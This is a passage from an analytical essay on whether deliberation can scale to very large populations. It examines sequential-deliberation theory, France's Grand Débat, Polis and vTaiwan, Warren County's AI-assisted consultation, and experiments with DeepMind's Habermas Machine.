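This is a good answer to the cost of an assembly like Snohomish's. A society that can give people a week's holiday could presumably give them a week for a major public question. Pay would also weaken Downs's argument for staying away, though it would not make anyone listen once they arrived. Paid time does much less to answer Dahl. If everyone got a paid day every week for public affairs and spent all of it reading, each person could read fifty words from each of 120,000 others in fifty weeks. That is the population of a small city. Political decisions can give people more time, but never enough to read eight billion contributions.

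### Chains of small conversations

Perhaps nobody needs to hear many people. Some computer scientists have tried to prove that a society can make a good choice through conversations between two or three people at a time. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method that starts with one person's favourite plan. Two people chosen at random then try to agree on something they both prefer to it, and if they fail, the existing plan stands. The result becomes the starting point for the next random pair.

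Suppose a town is planning a park, and the current plan has lights and toilets but no playground. Two people discuss the plan. One wants a playground and toilets but no lights, while the other wants a playground and lights but no toilets. They add the playground because they both want it, and they keep the lights and toilets because they disagree about them. The new plan, with all three features, is neither person's first choice, but it is closer than the current plan to what each of them wants.

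Fain and colleagues judge such a method by adding up how far the final plan is from each citizen's ideal and dividing this by the total for the best possible plan. They call this ratio the distortion, and a perfect method would score 1. Their method has an expected distortion of at most 1.208 in the long run. The expected distortion falls below 1.22 within nine rounds, which require at most 20 people, however large the population is.

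Suppose 30 percent of citizens want lights in the park. If the plan has no lights, a random pair will add them only if both members want them, which happens 9 percent of the time. If the plan has lights, a pair will remove them only if both members oppose them, which happens 49 percent of the time. In the long run, the plan will include lights about 16 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if one randomly chosen citizen decided alone. Letting pairs decide still gets some decisions wrong, and the worst case is close to this one, with a minority of just under 30 percent.

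The 1.208 bound depends on strong assumptions. Each person must have a fixed ideal plan, and their dissatisfaction must grow in proportion to a plan's distance from it. Each pair of people must settle on the compromise that standard economic bargaining theory predicts. The possible plans must also form a median graph, which means that for any three plans, exactly one plan lies on a shortest path between every two of them. Lists of yes-or-no choices, like those about the park, have this structure, and so do positions on a line, but many political questions may not. For more general spaces of options, Fain and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most 3.

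Later work studies ordinary votes and slightly larger groups. A vote records which option people prefer but not how strongly. Suppose 51 of 100 voters slightly prefer option A to B, while the other 49 want B and would hate A. A wins, even though it could cause nearly three times as much total dissatisfaction as B. This ratio, measured against the best option, is called distortion, and no fixed rule that uses only rankings can guarantee keeping it below 3. Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, show that random groups of three can lower the worst case to 2.78 if each group compares two options and picks the one with the smaller total distance from its members. The group size needed to get close to 1 does not depend on the number of options. The paper also cites research finding that pressure to conform appears at around five people, and that people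 in groups of more than eight become less candid and avoid hard topics.

In *Deliberation via Matching*, Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2025) pair voters who disagree about two options and let each pair choose between them. In the example above, 49 pairs would form, and all of them would choose B, because the member who prefers B cares a lot and the other hardly minds. With only two options, this lowers the worst-case distortion from 3 to 2. With more options the bound is 3, which is slightly better than 3.11, a limit that rules based only on head-to-head votes cannot beat. The method also works with a sample of voters, so in a large electorate a given person would very probably join at most one conversation.

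These results are evidence against the claim that good collective choices require enormous meetings. The pyramid of delegates permanently loses content at each handover because nobody higher up can restore it. In Fain and colleagues' chain, a bad compromise does less lasting damage because new people take part in every round and can undo it.

But the chain passes on a plan without the reasons for it. The pairs in Fain and colleagues' paper bargain, despite the word "deliberation" in its title, and Munagala and colleagues assume that conversation reveals how strongly people feel without changing what they want. Munagala and colleagues defend this partly by noting that a large population's preferences would stay the same even if the sampled voters changed their minds. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the option that best suits existing preferences. But the proofs don't help if billions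 of people are meant to hear objections and reconsider, because nearly all of them are left out of the conversation.

### Which costs AI can cut

AI can greatly reduce the work of finding, translating and condensing what people have said. If eight billion people each wrote fifty words about cooling the planet with reflective particles, and these contained 1,000 distinct arguments, software could pick out the arguments and put each into fifty words in the reader's own language. The resulting 50,000 words would take three hours and twenty minutes to read, compared with 3,000 years for everything people wrote. A model could also work directly from the records of all 800 million small groups, so that one handover would replace nine. Only tests of the summaries can show how much of the original such a large compression would preserve.

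Even with an AI's help, each participant has to understand the arguments, weigh them and perhaps revise their own view. An AI tutor might explain the monsoon to a bus driver faster than a textbook would, but the driver still has to follow the explanation. In Snohomish, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 percent, and others wanted a limit closer to 5 percent. Software could have estimated how each limit would affect county services, but the residents would still have had to decide how many mistakes they were willing to accept. Hillary Moralez joined the assembly hoping to end all county use of AI. After three weekends with people who disagreed with her, she came to see a use for it in services such as translation.

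Reading fifty words takes twelve seconds, but weighing a serious argument might take five minutes. At that rate, a reader would need 83 hours, about two working weeks, to weigh the 1,000 arguments, not counting time spent answering replies. Software could shorten this to about four hours by selecting the fifty arguments that matter most to each reader, but it would also determine which 950 the reader never considers.

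## What mass-participation exercises have achieved

Several governments have tried to involve their whole population in a debate. One of the largest attempts was France's Great National Debate of 2019, a response to the Yellow Vests, a movement that began by protesting against a fuel tax and went on to protest about living costs and political neglect. President Emmanuel Macron opened the debate in January and gave it two months. The government chose four themes: taxes and public spending, the organisation of the state, the green transition, and democracy and citizenship.

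### Who took part in France

People could take part in France's 2019 Grand Débat national by attending a local meeting, writing in a complaint book at the town hall, answering questionnaires online, sending a letter, or speaking to staff at stands in stations and post offices. Government sources put the total at 1.2 million participants. The figures in Dobler's *The 2019 Grand Débat national in France* show that this total is the sum of the estimates for the main channels, so somebody who went to a meeting and also filled in a questionnaire counts twice.

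The online figures vary with what people counted. In March 2019, Sébastien Lecornu, the minister for local authorities, told parliament that 475,439 people had made 1,932,881 contributions, a nearly final count recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Clôture du grand débat national*. Dobler gives 506,333 as both the number of contributors and the attendance at the local meetings, where nobody kept an official count, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error. Dobler's conclusion also mentions 2.8 million contributions, but that was the number of visits to the website.

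| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the website | 2.8 million | Dobler |
| Registered accounts | 647,324 | Dobler |
| Online contributors | 475,439 or 506,333 | Assemblée nationale; Dobler |
| Online contributions | 1,932,881 | Assemblée nationale |
| People at local meetings | About 500,000 (an estimate) | Dobler |

Even the number of contributors does not quite match the number of people who took part. Bégel and Vizier (2021), in *Méthodologie d’une analyse du Grand Débat National*, found that the tax questionnaire had 186,711 entries from 152,476 accounts. One account submitted it 115 times, and about a thousand accounts answered none of its questions.

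If about half a million people contributed online and another half a million came to meetings, with no overlap, then 1.5 percent of the French population took part, which matches Landemore's estimate. A national debate in 2003 had drawn almost a million people on the much narrower subject of schools.

The people who came to the meetings were unlike the Yellow Vest protesters. Independent researchers who handed out questionnaires found that participants were 57 years old on average. Almost half were retired, 62 percent had a degree and three-quarters owned their home. The Yellow Vests were about ten years younger and more likely to rent. Still, most participants had never joined a public discussion of this kind before.

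### Did participants answer one another?

At most of the roughly 10,000 local meetings, the organiser invited people in a conference room to speak in turn for about two hours. They described their experiences or put questions to an elected official, who replied. According to Dobler, participants could have a proper discussion with one another only where the organiser had set up small circles or themed tables. Landemore saw the usual hierarchies of age, gender and race take over because no facilitator divided the speaking time.

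Politicians also organised many of the meetings. Lecornu credited local elected officials with 60 percent of them. Dobler attributes 47.5 percent to members of parliament from Macron's party and their staff, but this breakdown has no separate entry for mayors, so the figure probably covers all elected organisers. Meetings took place in 22 percent of the municipalities where Macron won more than 30 percent of the first-round vote in 2017, but in only 1.2 percent of those where he won less than 12 percent.

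Participants on the government's website could not reply to one another. The independent guarantors who oversaw the debate had suggested letting people comment on one another's proposals, but the organisers did not add the feature, although the software would have allowed it. Yellow Vests ran a rival "True Debate" on a platform from the same company, where about 45,000 participants could add arguments to each proposal and vote for or against it.

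The best discussions probably took place in the regional conferences, where 1,404 randomly selected people worked in groups of five to eight for a day and a half. The organisers had planned to base this work on the local meetings but ran out of time. Landemore describes an hour-long slide presentation of provisional results on the first evening, which had no clear effect on what followed. Each group then presented its proposals to the full conference, which did not debate them. France therefore held a mass consultation that included some small discussions, with very little passing between them.

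### Sorting five million answers

The polling firm OpinionWay analysed the online answers and, according to the ESOMAR Foundation, had two and a half weeks to process more than five million pieces of text. Software from a partner firm, Qwam, grouped answers with similar wording, and staff checked the results. A consortium under the consultancy Roland Berger handled the complaint books and letters. When a member of parliament asked for the code, the government replied that the analysis relied on human intelligence with help from computers, not on artificial intelligence. However, the same reply, in the Assemblée nationale's *Pour un traitement ouvert des données collectées lors du « Grand débat »*, describes one contractor's program as deep learning.

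The official results were percentages. One question asked how to better represent the country's range of political views. Of the 118,356 contributions, the analysts put 42 percent under proportional representation, counted 31.5 percent as blank and left 20 percent unclassified. Across all the open questions, they left 15 to 30 percent of answers unclassified, and these may have included some of the most original ideas.

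Bellet, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *For more transparency in the automatic analysis of public consultations*, could not reproduce the official percentages because the firms had published neither their code nor the category they gave each answer. The researchers kept the official categories and sorted the answers again, using four standard ways of turning text into numbers. For one question about whom people trusted to represent them, the official share of answers about voting and elections was 3.8 percent, while the four methods gave between 22 and 31 percent. The gap shows how much a percentage can depend on the method, though the new figures are not necessarily closer to the truth, because the four methods put many answers into several categories at once.

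The main themes seem more reliable than the percentages. Bégel and Vizier counted common words and phrases in the same data and identified leading opinions that the official results confirmed a few days later. Their method also helped them spot lobbying. For example, about 565 contributions about deaf and hard-of-hearing people repeated the same passages.

In *Et si l'IA était au service de la démocratie ?*, Asseh, Dreuil and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the online answers using newer software from the firm Arlequin AI. The firm's co-founder, Hugo Micheron, argues in the foreword that the 2019 analysts treated each answer in isolation and so missed how people reasoned. The criticism is fair, but Micheron also presents the new tool as free of bias. Bellet and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt this, since somebody still has to choose how to represent and group the texts.

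### What the French government did next

Macron responded on 25 April 2019. As Thillaye (2019) reports in *Is Macron’s Grand Débat a Democratic Dawn for France?*, he rejected a central demand of the Yellow Vests, a referendum that citizens could trigger by petition. He also promised a convention of randomly selected citizens on climate policy, which eventually had 150 members. A government minister later told the Assemblée nationale that a €5 billion income tax cut would reach 16 million households from January 2020.

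Dobler concluded that the debate had no political outcome, which seems too harsh given the tax cut and the convention. But it is hard to know how much the debate contributed to either. Macron had already offered €10 billion in concessions under pressure from the protests, before anyone had filled in a questionnaire. Gilles Proriol, whose company had analysed contributions, complained that the president's office never received him to present the work, according to Le Labo de l'ESS (2026).

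People who wanted to read the complaint books in the archives had to justify their interest until the government opened the books to everyone in 2025. *Mise en ligne des cahiers de doléances du Grand Débat national* (2026), a press release from DITP, the state's public transformation agency, announced that AI would transcribe the books and that they would be online by 2027, eight years after people wrote their complaints. It puts the number of writers at more than 200,000, compared with an earlier estimate of 160,000.

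### A European conference and India's village assemblies

The European Union held its Conference on the Future of Europe from May 2021 to May 2022. The conference website machine-translated contributions between 24 languages and let people comment on one another's ideas. It had about five million unique visitors but only about 50,000 active participants. By February 2022, participants had posted some 16,000 ideas but only 22,000 comments, or about 1.4 per idea.

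Analysts grouped the ideas by theme and reported on them to four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens. Each panel sent 20 members to a plenary, where they sat with national and European politicians. The plenary agreed on 49 proposals, some of which would have required changes to the EU's treaties. On the day the conference ended, thirteen member governments said they opposed rushing into treaty change. But the European Commission later held more citizens' panels, so the conference may have had more effect on how the EU consults people than on how it works.

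India's village assemblies, or gram sabhas, are a permanent institution. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 1993 provides for an assembly of all registered voters in each village area, where residents can question officials about public works and who qualifies for benefits. Hundreds of millions of people have the right to attend, though far fewer do.

In a 2019 study, Ramya Parthasarathy, Vijayendra Rao and Nethra Palaniswamy analysed transcripts of village assemblies in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and found that residents challenged officials and raised real local needs. But women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or get a relevant answer from an official. Quotas for women in village government did little to make women speak more, but made officials more likely to respond to what women said. The quotas improved uptake, which means that other participants or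 decision-makers consider a contribution and respond to it. Because each assembly is local, people have a real chance of an answer, but the assemblies have no regular way of passing an argument on to the next village.

### How Polis turns votes into a map

Polis, also written Pol.is, handles large numbers by replacing replies with votes. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's short statements. The program records these votes as 1, −1 and 0 in a table with one row per voter and one column per statement. Suppose six residents of a growing town vote on four statements:

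| Voter | Build apartments downtown | Limit buildings to two storeys | Build sidewalks before houses | Widen the main road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cai | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dee | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eli | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fay | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each voter is now a point in a space with four dimensions, one for each statement. To draw an opinion map, Polis reduces the four dimensions to two with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the points vary most. The votes on apartments and on the height limit are exact opposites, so they combine into one horizontal axis. Ana, Ben and Cai are at 1.41 on this axis, and Dee, Eli and Fay are at −1.41. The axis accounts for 75 percent of the variation. The vertical axis is the vote on the main road, which puts one person from each side at 1, one at 0 and one at −1.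 The vote on sidewalks doesn't affect the map, because everyone voted the same way.

Polis then groups the voters into clusters. It picks provisional centres, assigns each voter to the nearest one and moves each centre to the middle of its voters, repeating the last two steps until nothing changes. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the number that separates the voters best. Here it finds two clusters, one with Ana, Ben and Cai and the other with Dee, Eli and Fay.

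The last step is to find statements that every cluster supports. For each cluster, Polis divides the number of agree votes plus one by the total number of votes plus two, so that a few votes don't count as certainty. It then multiplies the clusters' results together. The statement about sidewalks scores 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64. The one about apartments scores 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.16, and the one about the wider road scores 2/5 × 2/5, also 0.16.

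Multiplying protects small clusters. If all 900 people in one cluster supported a statement and all 100 in another opposed it, the statement would have 90 percent support overall but score only about 0.01. However, the score rates each statement separately, so it doesn't guarantee each group a proportional share of the final list.

### What disappears without replies

Polis records votes without reasons, so it would not show that Ana wants the sidewalks because she uses a wheelchair, while Dee hopes the extra cost will slow down new housing. If the council found a cheap way to build sidewalks, Dee might lose interest, and no one could have predicted that from the votes. Ben also can't ask Dee what she meant, or offer to accept a height limit on some streets in return for apartments on others.

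Polis does not allow replies because its designers wanted to avoid the pile-ons that ruin many online forums. That is a reasonable trade for mapping opinion, but a participant who wants to object has to write a new statement, which Polis shows to others without linking it to the original. People who have already voted on the original may never see the objection and have little reason to reconsider their votes.

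### From Taiwan to Kentucky

In Taiwan, volunteers and government officials dealt with this by making Polis one stage of a longer process called vTaiwan. In 2015, vTaiwan took up the rules for the ride-hailing company Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups supported requirements such as passenger insurance. Officials then discussed the results with Uber and taxi representatives in a live-streamed meeting, and the government later put several of the points into regulations. The crowd helped set the meeting's agenda, but the replies came from a few people in the meeting. By 2018, the organisers reported that vTaiwan had covered 26 issues and that over 80 percent had led to government action. The results did not bind the government, so this rate may be high partly because the issues chosen were ones officials were already willing to act on.

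More recent projects use a language model to sort and summarise what people wrote. In February and March 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, ran one called What Could BG Be? with Google's Jigsaw unit and a local strategy firm, Innovation Engine. Over 33 days, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes, according to Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered*. By comparison, a 2018 Polis exercise in Bowling Green, a city in the county, had about 2,000 participants, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. The 2025 participants made up about 5 percent of the county's roughly 150,000 people. PBS described them as about 10 percent of Bowling Green's residents, but the exercise covered the whole county. The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how well the participants represented the county.

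Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas. On average, each participant voted on 131 of them, or about 3 percent, and each idea received about 263 votes, which is plenty for estimating its popularity. But if an objection to an idea reached an average share of participants, about 97 percent would not have seen it, including most of those who had voted for the idea.

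Jigsaw's Sensemaker, a tool based on Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and summarized them. The published report includes a warning to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions. Jigsaw says the tool produces insights in minutes rather than months, which seems fair for the sorting, but the decisions took much longer. Volunteers had planned to deliver recommendations to the county in late 2025, but Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026), which lists nine priorities, did not reach the county's governing body until 30 April 2026, more than 13 months after voting closed.

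Those priorities are also hard to trace back to the votes. BG2050's *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which measured how evenly support was spread across the clusters, found that walkability was one of voters' clearest priorities and traffic on Scottsville Road one of their most immediate concerns. Calling the city an "AI capital" was unpopular. Yet the first two of the nine priorities are to tell a consistent story about the region and to attract new kinds of talent. Eight volunteer groups, including one for storytelling and one for talent, had started meeting before the public vote, and they combined its results with their own ideas. The analysis is now being used for the county's next comprehensive plan, which may follow the votes more closely. The analysis describes itself as a starting point for committees and not a replacement for deliberation.

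The pollster Scott Rasmussen applied the idea nationally with We the People, which recruited around 2,500 Americans in total, with participants from every congressional district, according to PBS. The organisers chose participants at random and balanced the sample by age, party and other traits, so it should represent the public better than the users of a website open to anyone, but it left out almost all Americans.

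*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that AI makes high-quality dialogue possible among tens of thousands of people. One of its examples is Fort Collins, Colorado, where AI helped the city analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. The analysis was useful, and a small city might not have managed it without AI, but the residents were writing to the city rather than to one another.

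### Persuasion and the missing comparison

Records like these can show roughly how many people took part, which subjects they raised and which policies came afterwards, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. In France, 53 percent of people at local meetings were satisfied with the discussion, but they could have been satisfied without being persuaded of anything. The agreement in Bowling Green may have existed before anyone opened the website, in which case Polis was useful for revealing it but no persuasion was needed.

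It is just as hard to work out what would have happened without these exercises. Macron's approval rating rose from about 20 percent in December 2018 to between 25 and 30 percent by April 2019, but the debate came soon after the €10 billion in concessions. Comparing towns that held meetings with towns that didn't would not isolate the debate's effect, because the towns that held them were already much friendlier to Macron. Warren County might well have planned more sidewalks without its exercise, too.

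The Indian evidence on quotas is stronger in this respect because a rule, rather than the villagers' own choice, determines which villages have reserved seats. This makes it easier to compare otherwise similar villages. To find out whether a discussion changes people's views, researchers would similarly need to question participants before and after it, along with comparable people who did not take part.

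## Experiments in which AI drafts a group's common statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports experiments by Google DeepMind researchers on the Habermas Machine, their AI mediator that drafts common statements. The researchers asked people for their views before and after using it, and compared them with people who only read one another's opinions. In all, 5,734 UK residents took part, but the machine never mediated between more than five of them at once, so the evidence concerns small groups. The experiments also used a language model that was already old when the paper came out.

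### How the machine writes a statement

Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long. The machine then uses two language models. One reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The other reads one person's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. Software treats the predicted rankings as ballots in an election among the drafts.

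The machine repeats this until it has several winning statements, usually four, and the participants rank those themselves. Each participant then writes a private critique of the group's favourite. The machine drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and that favourite, and the participants rank these too. Finally, they choose between the original favourite and the new one. One question takes about 15 minutes.

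Professional mediators sometimes work similarly, meeting each side privately before proposing a deal. Tessler and colleagues trained the machine on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups. The drafting model learned from statements that participants had rated highly. The predicting model learned from their rankings. If someone had ranked one statement above another, it learned to score the first higher for a person with that opinion.

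### An election with predicted votes

Suppose Priya wants the vote at 16, Tom wants to keep it at 18, and Lena would rather start small. To keep the example short, the machine drafts only three statements and predicts these rankings:

| Participant | Vote at 16 in all elections | Vote at 16 in local elections first | Stay at 18, teach politics in school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
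| Lena | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Tom | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a tie. The machine instead compares the statements in pairs. Lena and Tom prefer the local trial to voting at 16 in all elections, and Priya and Lena prefer it to keeping the voting age at 18. The local trial wins both comparisons two to one, so the machine selects it.

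This counting rule is called the Schulze method. It always picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, if one exists. If the majorities run in a circle, as they did for the three road options, it gives more weight to the larger majorities. Tessler and colleagues chose it partly because identical drafts do not split the vote, and a language model may write the same draft many times.

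A wrong prediction can change the result. If the model swapped Tom's second and third choices, the statement supporting the vote at 16 in all elections would win both of its contests, although Tom likes it least. The participants' own rankings can correct such a mistake only if they see a better statement.

Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the machine to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. But *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) found no clear benefit from choosing among more drafts. It tested a version of the machine built on a small Google model, Gemma 2, and scored how badly each statement fitted the group's members. The average score was 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with fifty (lower is better). Both results may be right, because no people rated the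 statements in the second study and its model had no special training for the task.

### How it compared with human mediators

The comparison with human mediators involved 439 participants in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group received some training, acted as mediator, and was promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The paper's abstract gives this finding next to the total of 5,734 participants, most of whom took no part in the comparison.

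The machine had a modest lead over the human writers, who were not professionals. Its statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for theirs, and participants tended to like longer statements. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it wrote statements in seconds rather than the minutes people needed.

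In the three main experiments, between 64 and 68 percent of participants preferred the revised statement to the original. To check whether this was only because they had put work into it, the researchers asked another 245 people to write critiques, then showed them some statements generated with those critiques and some generated without them. People ranked the first kind higher, which is good evidence that the machine, at least, used the critiques.

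### Did anyone change their mind?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, for example from 60 at a four-to-one split to 100 at unanimity. In the main experiments, agreement rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

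Participants' own reports suggest a similarly limited effect on their views. In 30 percent of cases they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60 percent they reported no change. Yet two-thirds of the time they chose the final group statement over their original paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought. Some of the machine's success may therefore have come from putting into words views people already shared.

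Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement. Their agreement did not change, so it is unlikely that the other groups converged only because members learned one another's opinions. Participants in this control could not reply to one another and wrote no critiques, although the paper's summary describes it as a direct exchange of views. Mediation therefore moved people more than reading did, but the experiment did not test whether it would move them more than an hour of conversation would.

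It is also unclear how much the AI itself mattered. In groups with human mediators, views converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the human's statement won. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but they suggest that collecting private opinions and then drafting a shared statement may explain the convergence, whoever writes the draft.

### What happened to minority views

To measure minorities' influence, Tessler and colleagues turned each text into a list of 768 numbers that captures some of its meaning, then used the list to place the text on a line between "I agree" and "I disagree". If the majority's opinions sit at 1 on this line and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

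The minority's average weight in the first statements was 0.29, which matched its average share of the group. In the revised statements the weight rose to 0.36, probably because people in the minority had more to criticise. The measure is rough, since a text's position on the line explained only 41 percent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed.

A minority can influence the group's statement and still lose supporters. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not shift further towards it, so repetition alone does not seem to explain the shift.

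### Two hundred people in small groups

Most participants came from a website that pays people to take part in research. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who as a group matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without hearing from experts.

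Agreement rose here too, and on some questions different groups moved the same way. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. The evidence was weaker for shifts towards a higher minimum wage, net zero emissions and encouraging national pride. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers checked whether the machine's statements leaned towards the positions that gained support, and found no significant link.

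The 200 people still worked in groups of up to five. They answered the same questions, but the machine did not write one statement for all 200.

### From five people to a thousand, and further

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues argue that the machine could serve much larger groups, because the amount of text leading models can process at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. A thousand opinions of average length come to only 65,000 words, but eight billion would come to 520 billion, far more than any current model could process at once.

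They also see problems with merging all the opinions in one step. A statement that thousands of people will endorse may be short and bland, and it is hard to check whether a text based on 1,000 opinions includes views that nobody expressed. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level.

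This process works like the pyramid of delegates, except that software passes the text up from layer to layer. Eight billion people would still need ten layers, but at 15 minutes a layer, one person could comment and vote at all ten in two and a half hours, far less than the forty hours members spent in Snohomish.

The pyramid could distort the result, however. If the majority prevails at every level, a position could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Over ten layers, less than 1 percent of the population could be enough. The machine is designed to find compromises, so its results would probably be less lopsided, but Tessler and colleagues have measured the minority's weight only within single small groups.

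They acknowledge that much of the proposal is untested. Even a table of ten is twice the size of the groups in their experiments, and they have not shown that people would endorse a statement merged from other groups' statements. They suggest that another AI could help people find errors, as AI critics have done with summaries in earlier research. They also don't know how well the system would work if people misstated their opinions to influence the result, or whether participants would still act in good faith if a real law depended on the outcome.

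Recruiting people may also be a problem. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) used a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany to study an "AI penalty", a lower willingness to join a deliberation when AI supports it. This penalty would not show up in a sample of people who had already agreed to use the machine.

### People who never address one another

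In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra compares the participants to people in isolated pods who interact only with a machine. He thinks it is misguided to call this deliberation. In his view, much of the value of democratic discussion comes from the disagreements and emotional reactions that the machine removes, because they help people understand what others care about. Low and colleagues' Habermolt removes even more of them by having AI agents take part in the participants' place.

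Tessler and colleagues reply that people may be more honest in private, where nobody can judge them, and that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view when surveyed. They concede that the machine does little to build trust or empathy, and that without trust, even a policy everyone supports in principle may be hard to carry out. But they also point out that meeting in person disadvantages the people it affects and leaves out, so including more people may be worth some loss of contact.

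The machine can pass on some replies between participants. In the dispute over the closed road, the neighbour who knew about the ambulance crews' key would never see the nurse's paragraph. But if the first draft mentioned ambulances, the neighbour could explain about the key in a critique, and the revised statement could include the explanation for the nurse to read. That would satisfy the loose reading of a reply, which requires someone to address the worry but not to respond directly to the person who raised it. This would fail if the first draft left out the ambulances. The machine also doesn't check facts, so it would pass on a false claim about the key in the same way.

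### Signing the same text for different reasons

Sætra also objects that the experiments measured support for a text, not whether participants came to respect or understand one another. The machine may only have found wording that left the underlying conflict unresolved. For example, Priya and Tom might both endorse the sentence "Young people deserve a greater say in politics" when Priya has in mind voting at 16 and Tom has in mind school councils.

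Tessler and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, but this is weaker evidence than a test of whether they could explain an opponent's reasons. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the machine's statements are vague, using about 70 statements on each of eight topics. The researchers had a language model play 30 readers with different outlooks and judge whether each statement would permit or prohibit various concrete actions. An action that split the readers evenly scored 1, one that split them nine to one scored 0.36, and one on which they all agreed scored 0. A statement's ambiguity was its average score across the actions.

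Opponents did not like the more ambiguous statements better. As ambiguity rose, fewer people strongly agreed with a statement and more were neutral or slightly agreed, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. This is some evidence that the machine's statements did not win people over by being vague. However, the simulated readers' scores matched those of real people only moderately well on university speech rules, the one area where Dong and colleagues compared them. One of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, also helped create the Habermas Machine.

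### The rule that picks the winner

Joshua Cohen, the philosopher behind the ideal of public argument among equals, and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the experiments in a letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (2025). Participants had found the machine's statements less biased than those of human mediators, but Cohen and Kugelberg argue that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of how much the designers' choices matter. They note that different voting procedures can produce very different results from the same opinions, and that changing the model's settings would also change which statements win (quoted in mattdpearce, *What if everybody argued at the same time?*).

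Suppose that in the voting-age example Lena now agrees with Priya, and the machine adds a fourth statement, for a vote at 17. Priya and Lena both prefer 16 in all elections, then the local trial, then 17, then 18. Tom prefers 18, then the local trial, then 17, then 16. The Schulze method picks 16 in all elections, because two of the three people put it first. Now suppose they instead take turns striking out the remaining statement they like least. Tom removes 16 in all elections, Priya removes 18 and Lena removes 17, which leaves the local trial, everyone's second choice.

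*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on vetoes like these. It argues that the Schulze method is poor at finding common ground because a slight majority can override everyone else. Under the proposed rule, a group's power to block a statement depends on its size. If 30 percent of participants all prefer more than 70 percent of the possible statements to a given one, that statement can't win. Tom is a third of the group and prefers three-quarters of the statements to 16 in all elections, so he can block it.

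Chooi and colleagues' method samples statements at random from a language model, and randomly chosen people each strike out one until a single statement is left. They prove that the number of people and statements needed depends on the precision of the guarantee, not on the size of the population. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, the method needs about 10,800 statements and almost as many people, whether the population is a city or the whole world. But the first person would have to find their least favourite among all 10,800 statements. In practice an AI would probably have to predict these vetoes, so the result would again depend on how accurate the predictions are. The method has been tested only on preferences that ChatGPT generated.

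Tessler and colleagues regard the voting rule as a strength of their design because people can see it and replace it, for instance with one that gives minorities more influence. The models that write the drafts and predict the rankings are much harder to inspect or replace. The researchers suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes, which would help people whose dialect or language the model understands poorly.

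Giving everyone an equal vote is a choice, and Spang and Coeckelbergh object to it in their letter *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. A mediator could give more weight to people who care more, but then everyone would have a reason to exaggerate how much they care. Other researchers propose publishing several statements instead of one, so that each sizeable group can find its position among them.

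### Does deliberation have to end in agreement?

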